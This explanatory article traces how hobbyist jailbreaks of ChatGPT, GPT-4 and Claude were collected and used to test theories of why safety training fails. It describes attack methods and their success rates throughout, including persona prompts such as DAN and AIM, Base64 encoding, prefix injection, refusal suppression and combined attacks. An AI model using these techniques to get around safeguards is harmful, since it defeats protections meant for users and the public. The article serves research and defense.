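# How hobbyists' jailbreaks became evidence for theories of why safety training fails

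## Refusal training and the forums that tested it

A large language model writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text comes next. Companies that offer these models as chatbots train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The term comes from the iPhone, whose owners bypassed Apple's restrictions to install their own apps. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users published the first jailbreaks for it the same day. Many came from hobbyists, people outside laboratories and universities who look for jailbreaks and share them on forums, chat servers and websites. During 2023 researchers began to collect and count these prompts and use them as evidence about why safety training fails.

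### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers train a chat model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, including web pages and books. In doing so, it learns grammar, facts and programming languages, because these help with prediction. A pretrained model doesn't reliably answer questions, and may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning teaches it to do what a user asks, and safety training teaches it to refuse certain requests. According to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), developers typically do safety training by adjusting the pretrained model using human preferences and feedback from other AI systems. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

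Refusal is a tendency in how the model replies. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* that when a user asked ChatGPT how to pick a lock, it declined, saying lock-picking was illegal. When given a role-play prompt from a public website, it cheerfully explained the tools and steps. The model had the information all along. Safety training had changed the probabilities of the opening words of its replies, so a plain request of this sort led to an apology.

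*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides firmer evidence than a single example. The researchers put the same forbidden questions to six models, with and without jailbreak prompts. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, answered 5.3% of the questions about illegal activity when they came alone. With a jailbreak prompt it answered 51.7% on average, and with the most effective prompt it answered all of them. The researchers changed only the prompt, so the model already had whatever it drew on for its answers. These percentages don't measure whether the answers were correct. Wei and colleagues did not score accuracy in their own tests either, and reported only anecdotally that such answers often looked informative.

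The same experiment included two small open models of about the same size, neither trained with RLHF. Dolly, released by the company Databricks, answered 77.3% of the questions about illegal activity with no jailbreak. Vicuna, which its makers had trained on text generated by ChatGPT, answered 6.7%, apparently because it had learned to refuse from examples in that text. The comparison is loose, since the two started from different pretrained models.

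### Measuring a jailbreak

Wei and colleagues define the attack more exactly. The user replaces a prompt *P*, which the model refuses, with a modified prompt *P′*, and the attack succeeds if the reply is on topic for *P*. They assume black-box access, meaning that the attacker can send prompts and read replies but cannot see the training data or the model's weights (the numbers set by training). In their tests the attacker also could not edit the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or alter earlier messages. Anybody with an account and a web browser has this much access, which helps to explain how students and office workers could take part. A jailbreak aims to draw out something the model can do, unlike the inputs in older research on "adversarial examples", which were meant to make a model go wrong.

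Researchers score jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of test requests for which a jailbreak gets a model to give a forbidden answer, as judged by people or another model. Shen and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it answered the question, so a general description of the subject was a failure. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases, and ignored quality, so the two papers' rates are not directly comparable.

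The rate should also be compared with how often the model answers the same questions without a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues took their thirteen kinds of forbidden question from OpenAI's usage policy, which at that time covered legal opinions and political lobbying as well as malware and fraud. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the lobbying questions without a jailbreak and 89.6% with one. Over all thirteen kinds, jailbreak prompts raised the average from 41.0% to 68.5%, but the effect was very large on the questions the model normally refused and almost zero on several others.

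### From release day to the prompt-sharing sites

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gathered the first methods in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, mostly from posts on Twitter. He wrote that people had found several by the end of the day, and that there were already signs OpenAI was adding safeguards. On 4 December, in *A new AI game*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) described a game in which the player asks for ideas for crimes, receives a refusal, and then tries to persuade the model to answer. He noted that people were already calling this "jailbreaking". He also found that the model became much harder to persuade if the chat opened with a refused request, because it takes earlier messages into account.

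About a week after ChatGPT's release, a user of the forum LessWrong retested known jailbreaks in *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*. One that had worked on 4 December had partly stopped working by the time the user wrote the post. The AI Incident Database (2022), a public catalogue of AI failures, listed the post under the heading "Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease".

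Over the following months, the activity settled in a few places. On Reddit, the forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak gained 12,800 members in six months. Smaller groups used Discord servers that people joined by invitation. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, opened the website Jailbreak Chat (jailbreakchat.com) early in 2023. He posted his own prompts and others from Reddit and elsewhere, and visitors could add more and vote each one up or down according to how well it worked. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) later used archived vote counts to trace which prompts rose and fell during 2023. FlowGPT, a site for sharing prompts of every kind, let users tag entries as jailbreaks.

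Metz found university professors using jailbreaks alongside anonymous Reddit users and tech workers. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology had used one to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a basketball tournament. OpenAI told Metz that it encouraged people to push the limits of its models, although it might warn, suspend or ban a user who kept breaking its policies. Its president, Greg Brockman, reposted one of Albert's jailbreaks and called "democratized red teaming" one reason for releasing the models. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. O'Brien (2023) reported in *White House is working with hackers to 'jailbreak' ChatGPT's safeguards* that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies agreed in May 2023 to open their models to outside hackers for testing.

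### A census of 1,405 jailbreaks

Shen and colleagues made the fullest count of hobbyists' jailbreaks. They collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, and classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. They identified jailbreaks differently depending on the source.

| Source | What Shen and colleagues treated as a jailbreak | Prompts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
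| Reddit (three forums) | Posts with tags such as "Jailbreak"; every prompt in r/ChatGPTJailbreak | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord (six servers) | Posts with tags such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass" | 1,106 | 469 |
| FlowGPT | Prompts with the user tag "jailbreak" | 8,754 | 405 |
| AIPRM (a browser extension with a prompt library) | Prompts with "jailbreak" in the title, description or text | 3,930 | 25 |
| Jailbreak Chat | Every prompt | 79 | 79 |
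| Two open datasets | Prompts that two of the researchers picked out by hand | 216 | 2 |

The jailbreaks came from 803 user accounts. Of these, 632 (about 79%) shared a jailbreak only once, and Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs did most of the sharing. But 28 accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. The busiest account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 over 250 days, and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

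The labels mostly come from how users tagged their own posts. As a check, three people sorted a random sample of 200 supposed jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement). That figure measures how consistent the three checkers were, not how often the users' tags were right.

Piet and colleagues examined the prompts more closely because they wanted to train a program to detect jailbreaks and judged the labels inadequate for that. They began with a larger set from the same project, 3,219 prompts, and cut it to 2,674 by removing duplicates. They kept about 900 of these as general-purpose jailbreaks, which work with any forbidden request, and threw out 1,036 prompts from FlowGPT that were long role-play stories for producing explicit content. Such a story may still be a jailbreak in the broader sense, so the cut does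 not give an error rate for the original 1,405. It does bear on the census's finding that Reddit and Discord supplied most of the jailbreaks until August 2023, while websites supplied more than 75% from September. Some of that apparent migration may be FlowGPT users tagging erotic fiction as jailbreaks. The shift also did not last everywhere, since *PrompTrend* (2025), a later collection, traced 42.9% of its jailbreaks to a first appearance on Discord.

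The census also misses much of the activity. It contains fewer than ten jailbreaks from December 2022, although Mowshowitz and others were publishing them from the first evening, largely because it covers Twitter only through a small dataset of prompts from images. It covers six Discord servers. Some Discord users asked others to keep their prompts off public platforms to avoid detection, and one family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The census also leaves out people who never post. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly in mid-2024. About a quarter said they had tried to get an answer after a refusal, often out of curiosity or for fun. The answers were self-reported, and a second polite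 request would have counted, but the survey suggests that the census's 803 accounts were a small part of a much larger activity.

### Finding, explaining and repairing

Forum prompts relied on a few recurring tricks: telling the model how to begin its reply, forbidding the usual phrases of refusal, putting the request in code, and casting the model as a character who would not refuse. For any of these, a claim that hobbyists or researchers "led" could mean that they were the first to find the weakness, explain it, or repair it, and different people could have been first at each.

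Albert argued in VentureBeat's *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch* that a thousand people writing jailbreaks would discover far more new methods than ten researchers in a laboratory. The public record of ChatGPT's first week fits his view, but public records favour people who publish, and a company that discovers a weakness in private testing may leave no dated record of it. Researchers had also met the general problem before ChatGPT's release. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence, but skilled prompt writers could still get round the training. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described ChatGPT as the same experiment on the world stage.

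An explanation of a jailbreak should give a reason why it works and preferably predict which others will. In December 2022, commentators offered partial explanations. Mowshowitz argued that people will find a way to use any capability a system has, and that "no amount of output tuning" removes the capability. Willison suspected that nobody could fix the problem, because a model that works by predicting the next word cannot learn an absolute rule, though he called this an intuition. Both arguments are reasons to expect that some jailbreak will always exist, but neither identifies which kinds will work. In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two more specific hypotheses, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and used them to design new jailbreaks.

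Only the developer can retrain a model that it keeps on its own servers, but hobbyists can show whether a repair holds. Albert found that fewer than 10% of the jailbreaks in his catalogue worked on GPT-4 when it came out in March 2023, and said that he needed about a day to devise and generalise a new one. Shen and colleagues ran their main set of prompts against three successive versions of GPT-3.5, and the average success rate went from 68.5% on the March version to 67.1% in June and 10.3% in November 2023. The November version refused even to add one and one when the request was placed inside one of the old prompts, which led the researchers to suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against those prompts. Light rewording raised the success rate of the strongest prompt from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. The change had blocked a set of known texts, and a full repair would also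 have to stop the same trick in new words.

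## The 2023 study that drew a theory from forum prompts

To block a jailbreak however it is worded, a developer needs some idea of why it works. In July 2023, Wei and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, offered an explanation in *Jailbroken*. They used it to design their own jailbreaks, which they compared with popular prompts from a hobbyists' website. They gave a talk on the paper at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning, and it became the standard reference on why safety training fails.

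### Two hypotheses and the training stages behind them

Pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training have different goals, which don't conflict on most prompts. The competing objectives hypothesis is that a jailbreak sets text prediction or instruction following against refusal. Wei and colleagues describe a forced choice, in which the attacker writes a prompt for which pretraining or instruction tuning has made every reply except the forbidden answer much less likely.

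Prefix injection, which asks the model to begin its reply with words that make a refusal unlikely, shows both conflicts. The request is harmless in itself, and instruction tuning penalises a model for ignoring harmless instructions. Once the model has written the words, pretraining makes it likely to continue by complying, because few texts in the corpus open with cheerful agreement and then refuse.

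Mismatched generalization is the hypothesis that a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training does not cover. The pretraining corpus is far larger and more varied than the safety training data, so the model learns to read things that no safety example contained. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits. Wei and colleagues think that large models learned to read Base64 during pretraining but that safety training probably included no requests written in it, so the models can follow such requests but never learned to refuse them.

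The two hypotheses call for different fixes. More examples of refusal will not remove competing objectives, because the problem is what training optimises. Mismatched generalization comes from gaps in what the safety examples cover, and a developer could in principle widen that coverage.

### What the study took from hobbyists

On 13 April 2023 the researchers took four prompts from Jailbreak Chat, Alex Albert's website. Dev Mode v2 and AIM had the most votes, and Evil Confidant and Dev Mode with Rant had the highest "JB score", another ranking on the site. All four are persona prompts, which ask the model to speak as a character who would not refuse. The researchers changed only the names of companies and models, so that prompts written for ChatGPT could be used on Anthropic's Claude.

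They also drew on hobbyists for ideas. To explain competing objectives, they analyse DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a persona prompt from a Reddit post of December 2022, and a jailbreak from a tweet by Roman Semenov, which lets the model lecture on content policy and then makes it change course. For mismatched generalization, they cite a tweet by the computer scientist Boaz Barak about Morse code and a Reddit post about splitting sensitive words into pieces. One of their thirty methods, in which the model itself rewrites a request in a disguised form, comes from a post on LessWrong. They also cite Zvi Mowshowitz's release-day collection and "The Waluigi Effect", a LessWrong essay by Cleo Nardo.

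Wei and colleagues acknowledge that variants of several of their methods appeared in public discussion. Hobbyists had already found most of the components. The paper added a reason for grouping them and a way to decide what to try next.

### Thirty methods, three models

The thirty methods include a control, which sends the request unchanged, and several altered versions of other methods. The rest are the four forum prompts, a method that puts the text of Evil Confidant into the system prompt, two methods that use a model to disguise the request, three combinations of tricks, and single tricks such as Base64 or a demand for an unusual style.

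The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo between 26 April and 1 May 2023, with one later rerun to fix a typing error, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 between 2 and 6 May. They kept the testing periods short because the companies could update the models at any time. They set each model to give its most probable reply, which removes most of the randomness.

They used two sets of forbidden requests. The curated set of 32 combines all 16 harmful examples from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 with 16 adapted from Anthropic's red teaming. These are hard cases for a jailbreak because the companies had used such examples to inform their safety training. For the held-out set, the researchers had GPT-4 write 500 harmful requests, removed near-duplicates, and dropped any that GPT-4 or Claude answered without a jailbreak. That left 317, which they did not look at until they had collected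 the data. They ran every method on the curated set, but ran only the three strongest on the held-out set, using GPT-4 and Claude.

The three researchers labelled the replies by hand using a written rubric, because many replies were encoded or contained errors that an automatic check would have failed on. They saw the modified prompt alongside each reply, so they knew which method they were judging. They also put a harmless question (the answer was "unicorn") through every method to see whether a model could still answer anything under it.

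### The best forum prompt against the best combinations

AIM was the strongest of the forum prompts on GPT-4. The comparable attacks were combinations that the researchers built up in steps. The smallest combined prefix injection, refusal suppression (instructions that rule out the usual forms of refusal) and Base64. The four-trick version added demands about style, and the five-trick version also asked for content in the manner of a particular website. The table gives their attack success rates.

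| Model and requests | AIM | Four-trick combination | Five-trick combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 32 curated | 75% | 69% | 94% |
| GPT-4, 317 held-out | 86% | 86% | 93% |
| Claude v1.3, 32 curated | 0% | 84% | 81% |
| Claude v1.3, 317 held-out | 0% | 89% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 32 curated | 97% | 3% | 3% |

On GPT-4, the attacks built from the theory did modestly better than AIM, which hobbyists had developed by trial and error. On the curated set, the five-trick combination got answers to 30 requests and AIM got answers to 24. When the researchers let GPT-4 vary its replies at random and averaged five tries per request, that lead shrank to 84% against 76%. On the held-out set, the five-trick combination led by seven points, with margins of error of three and four points, and AIM tied with the four-trick combination. AIM is itself a combination, since it joins role play to a fixed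 label that the model must write before each forbidden answer.

The results for Claude v1.3 are the best evidence that the theory added something. The model refused every request under AIM, and the other three forum prompts drew answers to 0%, 0% and 9% of requests. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude against harmful role play. A hobbyist who knew only persona prompts would have concluded that the model was safe, but the two hypotheses gave researchers reason to try very different inputs. Three combinations based on those hypotheses drew answers to between 66% and 84% of the curated requests.

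The comparison was uneven, though. Visitors to Jailbreak Chat had voted on prompts for ChatGPT, and Anthropic announced Claude v1.3 five days after the researchers selected prompts from the site, so nobody there had had a chance to adapt one to the new model. The result shows that a theory helped three researchers jailbreak a new model faster than existing prompts could, but not what hobbyists would have managed with the same model and a few weeks.

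The order was reversed for GPT-3.5 Turbo. All three combinations contain Base64, which the model could not read, and nearly all its replies to them were unclear. Mismatched generalization explains this well, because the hypothesis requires the model to have an ability that safety training missed. Here it predicts where an attack should fail as well as where it should work.

Success on GPT-4 rose from 56% to 69% to 94% as the researchers added tricks, and they concluded that combinations of simple attacks may be the hardest to defend against. Their tests don't separate the benefit of drawing on both hypotheses from that of adding more tricks. For every curated request, on each of the three models, at least one of 28 methods got an answer. On the held-out requests, at least one of the top three methods succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

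### Why larger models would not solve the problem

Wei and colleagues argue that neither weakness will disappear as developers train bigger models on more data. They trace competing objectives to the formula that training optimises, assuming that GPT-4 was trained like InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model with a published method. That formula rewards replies people prefer, but it also includes a term for ordinary text prediction and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model's probability distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. These two additions preserve the model's general abilities, but they also mean that safety training always trades refusal against the habits of pretraining. A larger model trained with the same formula faces the same trade-off. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to bring human values into pretraining itself.

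*Jailbroken* argues that scale could make mismatched generalization worse. GPT-4 could follow instructions in Base64, which GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, but it had fewer safeguards there than in plain English. Safety training has to cover each new ability and its combinations with others, so the number of cases grows much faster than the number of abilities. The paper predicted that GPT-5 might reliably read ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher that GPT-4 handled badly.

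The evidence for this is thin, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 differed in their safety training as well as their capabilities. Some jailbreaks also worked better on GPT-4 and others worse. AIM's success rate fell from 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 75% on GPT-4, and Evil Confidant's fell from 66% to zero. The comparison therefore supports the narrower claim that a more capable model is open to different jailbreaks. Jailbreaks of more capable models may also do more harm, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities (2026)* reports that, among newer models, the more capable ones lose much less accuracy when they answer under a jailbreak.

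The researchers conclude from the argument about scale that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a requirement they call safety-capability parity. If a company screens requests with a smaller, cheaper model that cannot decode Base64, that model will pass a Base64 request on to a larger one that can. Human reviewers also struggle with disguised text, and will struggle more if models learn subtler ways to hide meaning in ordinary-looking replies. Models can also find these gaps themselves. When the researchers asked Claude to disguise a request in a form it could later reconstruct, it sometimes chose Base64 without any hint, and GPT-4 produced a disguised spelling in Spanish.

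The argument suggests that parity is necessary for a safeguard that works by understanding its input. A weak filter could instead block whatever it can't read, but it would then refuse people with harmless reasons to paste in code. Parity may not be enough, because a safeguard as capable as the model but trained on the same narrow range of examples could miss the same requests.

### Indirect evidence and overlapping categories

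Both hypotheses concern training, which the researchers could not see because OpenAI and Anthropic had published neither the models' weights nor their safety data. Wei and colleagues say that they were "limited to indirect confirmation", and call for others to repeat the work on open models. The claim that safety training contained no Base64 is a reasonable guess about two companies' private data. The researchers did test versions of individual tricks with the supposedly crucial element changed, and these worked less well. Such tests show that particular wording matters, but not which stage of training makes it matter.

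The two categories also overlap. The paper lists demands for an unusual style under competing objectives, because a professionally worded refusal doesn't fit the style. It lists demands for unusual output formats, such as the data format JSON, under mismatched generalization, because safety training probably never covered them. One of the thirty methods is a style demand that asks for JSON. Base64 also fits both categories. The attack worked much better when the model also had to reply in Base64, and the researchers explain that the opening of a reply steers the rest, which is the principle behind prefix injection.

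Claude's resistance to AIM also complicates the paper's explanation. The paper attributes the success of persona prompts to competing objectives, a problem that more safety examples should not fix. Yet Anthropic seems to have made Claude resist nearly all of these prompts by training on prompts of that kind. The conflict may be real but resolvable through training when the pattern is familiar, or the problem may always have been that safety training didn't cover such prompts.

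### Sorting prompts by their form

Other researchers sorted forum prompts in 2023 without any theory of training. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, took 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, the site AIM came from. Three of the researchers classified the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an online guide. They revised the list until they agreed on ten patterns in three types. "Pretending" changes the setting of the conversation but keeps the question. "Attention shifting" turns the question into another task, such as completing a text or translating. "Privilege escalation" tells the model that its restrictions no longer apply. One prompt can belong to several types.

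Pretending appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts, and only one prompt used translation. This helps explain the result on Claude. The four top prompts from Jailbreak Chat were all persona prompts because almost everything on the site was. Encoded requests circulated on Reddit and Twitter but had hardly reached Jailbreak Chat, the best-known collection. The hypothesis of mismatched generalization gave the Berkeley researchers a reason to look at them.

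Liu and colleagues then ran the prompts 31,200 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Success rates ranged from 69.0% for prompts that asked the model to run a program to 93.5% for those that asked it to simulate being jailbroken. These averages are too high because they include questions on political lobbying and government decisions that ChatGPT answered without any jailbreak. The catalogue records which patterns people used and how well they worked, but it is little help in predicting whether an untried pattern would work.

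In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) criticized existing classifications, including that of Wei and colleagues, as "often adhoc, lacking a theoretical background". They proposed sorting jailbreaks by the level of language each one manipulates: spelling and encoding, choice of words, sentence structure, literal meaning, or meaning in context. A revised version of the paper applied this scheme to the methods Wei and colleagues had studied, classing Base64 under encoding, prefix injection under sentence structure, refusal suppression under literal meaning, and AIM under context. This put prefix injection and refusal suppression in different categories, though Wei and colleagues explain both by one hypothesis. The linguistic scheme has overlaps of its own, with style demands and one method involving poems each under two headings. But anyone can apply it by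 reading the prompt, whereas applying Wei and colleagues' two hypotheses requires knowing how a company trained its model.

### Two attempts at proof

Mathematical accounts of jailbreaks appeared both before and after the Berkeley paper. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, first posted in April 2023, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

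*M* = *αB* + (1 − *α*)*G*

Here *M* gives the probability of each sentence the model might write, *B* and *G* are the bad and good sources, and *α* is the share of the bad source before any prompt. Each sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and the model's behaviour is the average score of what it writes. In this theory, safety training makes *α* very small.

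A prompt changes the shares. Text that is typical of *B* makes *B* the likelier source of whatever comes next, in the same way that evidence raises the odds of a hypothesis. Suppose that each such sentence multiplies the odds of *B* against *G* by about e^*β*, where *β* measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart. After *n* sentences the odds are roughly *α*·e^(*βn*), and *B* dominates once *n* passes log(1/*α*)/*β*. The paper's main theorem makes this exact. A prompt of

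(1/*β*)(log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average score within *ε* of the bad source's ceiling. Because *α* enters only through its logarithm, suppression buys little. At a *β* of 10, which lies within the range the researchers estimated for Meta's Llama models, making the bad source a hundred times rarer lengthens the required prompt by less than half a sentence. Only removing the behaviour entirely, so that *α* is zero, escapes the theorem. A protective system prompt merely increases the length needed, in proportion to its own length.

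Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model trained with RLHF. No one can extract the bad source from a real model, so they trained a second copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. Their fitted values implied that about three sentences would be enough to make the model behave badly, and the experiment roughly agreed. The behaviours they tested were traits such as disagreeableness, not answers to dangerous requests. They also found that *β* was about five times smaller in the version without RLHF, so they conjectured that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. The idea of a model as a blend of characters came partly from "The Waluigi Effect", a LessWrong forum essay that the Berkeley researchers also cited.

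Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, divide a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous device, and a query, the words that ask about it. The attacker may change the query but not the concept. The concept determines which answers are possible, and the query changes only their probabilities. A jailbreak is a query that raises the total probability of harmful answers above some small threshold. If rewording can shift the model's probabilities by up to a distance *ε*, the chance that a jailbreak exists has a lower bound, which rises with *ε* and with the number of harmful answers relative to safe ones. Su, Kempe and Ullrich expect this bound to be high because harmful answers can take endless forms while refusals are few. Their conclusion depends largely on the assumption that safety training makes harmful answers improbable without eliminating them. They support this with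 experiments that drew such answers from trained models just by changing how the software picks each next word.

Su and colleagues trace that survival to the KL penalty in RLHF, the same term that the Berkeley researchers blame for competing objectives. Because they were training an open model, they could also change the penalty. For harmful requests only, they made it compare the model with how its starting version behaved when a reminder about ethical standards came before the request. This pulled the model towards safer replies. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0%, and on another set, AdvBench, from 28.4% to 20.9%. For jailbreaks written by people, the HarmBench rate fell from 37.2% to 31.1%. The score on a general test of helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6. This is more direct evidence than the Berkeley researchers could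 obtain, and it suggests that the penalty plays some part. The gains are small enough that it may not be the main cause, though a fixed reminder is a crude correction.

Both theorems, like the informal arguments of Willison and Mowshowitz, predict only that some jailbreak will exist. Neither would have led anyone to try Base64 on Claude. The two Berkeley hypotheses don't prove anything, but people can use them to decide which kinds of jailbreak to try.

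### Fitting new jailbreaks to the two hypotheses

Later papers often use the two hypotheses to explain an attack that has already worked. *Speak Out of Turn (2024)*, a study of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, uses both. It treats the model's tendency to follow instructions across turns as a case of competing objectives, and the scarcity of long conversations in safety data as a case of mismatched generalization. Both explanations are plausible, and the attack's success supports them equally.

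A successful jailbreak is by definition a request that safety training failed to make the model refuse, so in a loose sense mismatched generalization describes every jailbreak. Almost every jailbreak also contains an instruction that the model follows, so competing objectives can be used to explain it too. Failed jailbreaks fit the theory just as easily. GPT-4 refused 84% of the curated requests when the Berkeley researchers wrote them in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking symbols, although it answered a harmless question in the same spelling. Mismatched generalization allows that safety training sometimes carries over to a new form and sometimes doesn't, but gives no rule for predicting which will happen.

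A sharper test would need a model with public training data. Researchers could choose some kinds of input that its safety examples included and some that they didn't, predict which requests the model would refuse, and check. If the model still complied with harmful requests in a form that the safety examples covered well, that would count against mismatched generalization as the explanation for that form and point towards competing objectives.

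Some later papers have loosened the definitions. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs (2024)* presents the two hypotheses as the established mechanism and extends them to models that handle images. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models (2025)* more cautiously calls them a prominent hypothesis, says the reasons for failure "remain insufficiently understood", and tries to refine them by the areas of language that each stage of training covers. But it reduces competing objectives to a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, which leaves out text prediction, half of the Berkeley researchers' explanation for prefix injection.

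The scheme was still in use in 2026. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (2026)* sorts attacks into the two types before proposing a way to detect them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment (2026)* tries to confirm mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model resists individually, on the reasoning that the combination takes the model beyond what safety training covered. The Berkeley combinations worked in much the same way, but their designers attributed the results to both hypotheses, and the success of a combined attack does not show which interpretation is correct.

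Jailbreak benchmarks have mostly used other categories. *BELLS-O (2026)*, which evaluates systems that screen prompts, groups jailbreaks by whether they disguise the text, apply psychological pressure or rearrange the content. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 (2026)* has eight categories and, by convention, resolves overlaps by filing each attack under its dominant mechanism. All its attacks come from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The *AI Security Leaderboard (2026)* also takes most of its techniques from public sources. Because a jailbreak usually combines several techniques, it catalogues them individually and scores particular combinations. Combinations were also the kind of prompt that did best on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023.

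## Prefix injection and replies that begin by agreeing

Prefix injection, in which the user dictates the first words of the reply, is one of the simplest tricks the Berkeley researchers tested. Hobbyists had been dictating openings for months before researchers published an explanation. Later work traced the weakness to safety training, which has most of its effect on the first few words of a reply.

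### Set openings in hobbyists' prompts

The earliest dated public example found so far is DAN, a persona prompt that a Reddit user called walkerspider posted in December 2022. Slashdot described an early exchange in which ChatGPT, asked for the date and time, said as itself that it couldn't know and as DAN gave a time on 14 December 2022. According to Wei and colleagues, the prompt also instructed the model to begin DAN's answers with a label bearing the character's name. The label doesn't express agreement, but it identifies the speaker as a character the prompt has already described as able to do anything.

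Other people may have used set openings earlier. The text of *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* mentions acting, fiction, poems and polite insistence but no set openings, though most of its examples are screenshots.

By spring 2023 the technique was common. The prompt Roman Semenov tweeted put the fixed words in the middle of the reply, after the lecture on content policy. Dev Mode with Rant, a prompt on Jailbreak Chat, did much the same. All four prompts that Wei and colleagues took from that site made the model write fixed text, such as a character's name, the name of a special mode or an emoji, before a forbidden answer.

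In April 2023, Fortune (2023) printed a reply to the lock-picking question from a model playing an "evil confidant", which began with "Absolutely". In the version of the prompt that Wei and colleagues tested, the only fixed text in the reply was an emoji, so the model may have supplied the agreement itself.

### Why the opening words matter

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

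P(reply) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The model cannot go back and delete a token. If its first few tokens are an apology, a refusal is the most natural continuation, but a refusal would contradict an opening that cheerfully agrees.

Prefix injection has to succeed twice. The model must first follow the instruction and write the opening, and it must then continue with the forbidden answer instead of turning back. An example with invented probabilities shows how the two combine. Let *a* be the chance that the reply opens agreeably, *c* the chance of a forbidden answer after such an opening, and *r* the chance of one after any other opening. Then

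P(forbidden answer) = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Suppose that *r* is 1%. In a model with ordinary safety training, *c* is 90%, because the model almost never turns back. In a model that the developer has trained to turn back, *c* is 5%.

| Invented example | Chance of an agreeable opening (*a*) | Forbidden answers if *c* is 90% | Forbidden answers if *c* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
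| Prompt asks for an agreeable opening | 30% | 27.7% | 2.2% |
| Agreeable opening already in place | 100% | 90% | 5% |

The two models look almost equally safe on plain requests, so a developer who tests only those could easily miss the difference. The developer can block the trick by teaching the model either to ignore the instruction, which keeps *a* low, or to turn back after it has begun to agree, which lowers *c*. Only lowering *c* helps if an attacker can insert the opening directly, without asking the model to write it.

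### The test with a neutral greeting

Wei and colleagues replaced the opening with "Hello!" to check whether its content mattered. A greeting is just as easy for the model to write, but a refusal can follow it naturally. The table shows how many of the 32 curated requests each model answered.

| Model | Request alone | Neutral greeting | Agreeable opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) | 7 (22%) |
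| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) | 9 (28%) |
| Claude v1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The GPT-4 result is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it rests on very few requests. In the most favourable case, both requests that GPT-4 answered after the greeting were among the seven it answered after the agreeable opening. The two versions would then differ on five requests, all in the same direction. If the wording made no difference, all five would still favour the same version about one time in sixteen. With less overlap, the evidence would be weaker. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result, nine against one, would occur by chance at most about one time in fifty. Together, the two results make it likely that the wording matters, but they give only a rough idea of how much.

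The agreeable opening was also longer than the other, began with a villain's laugh and said that the speaker no longer cared. Some of its effect may have come from the character this suggested, in which case the test partly measured the effect of a persona prompt. A plain, polite agreement of the same length would have been a better comparison.

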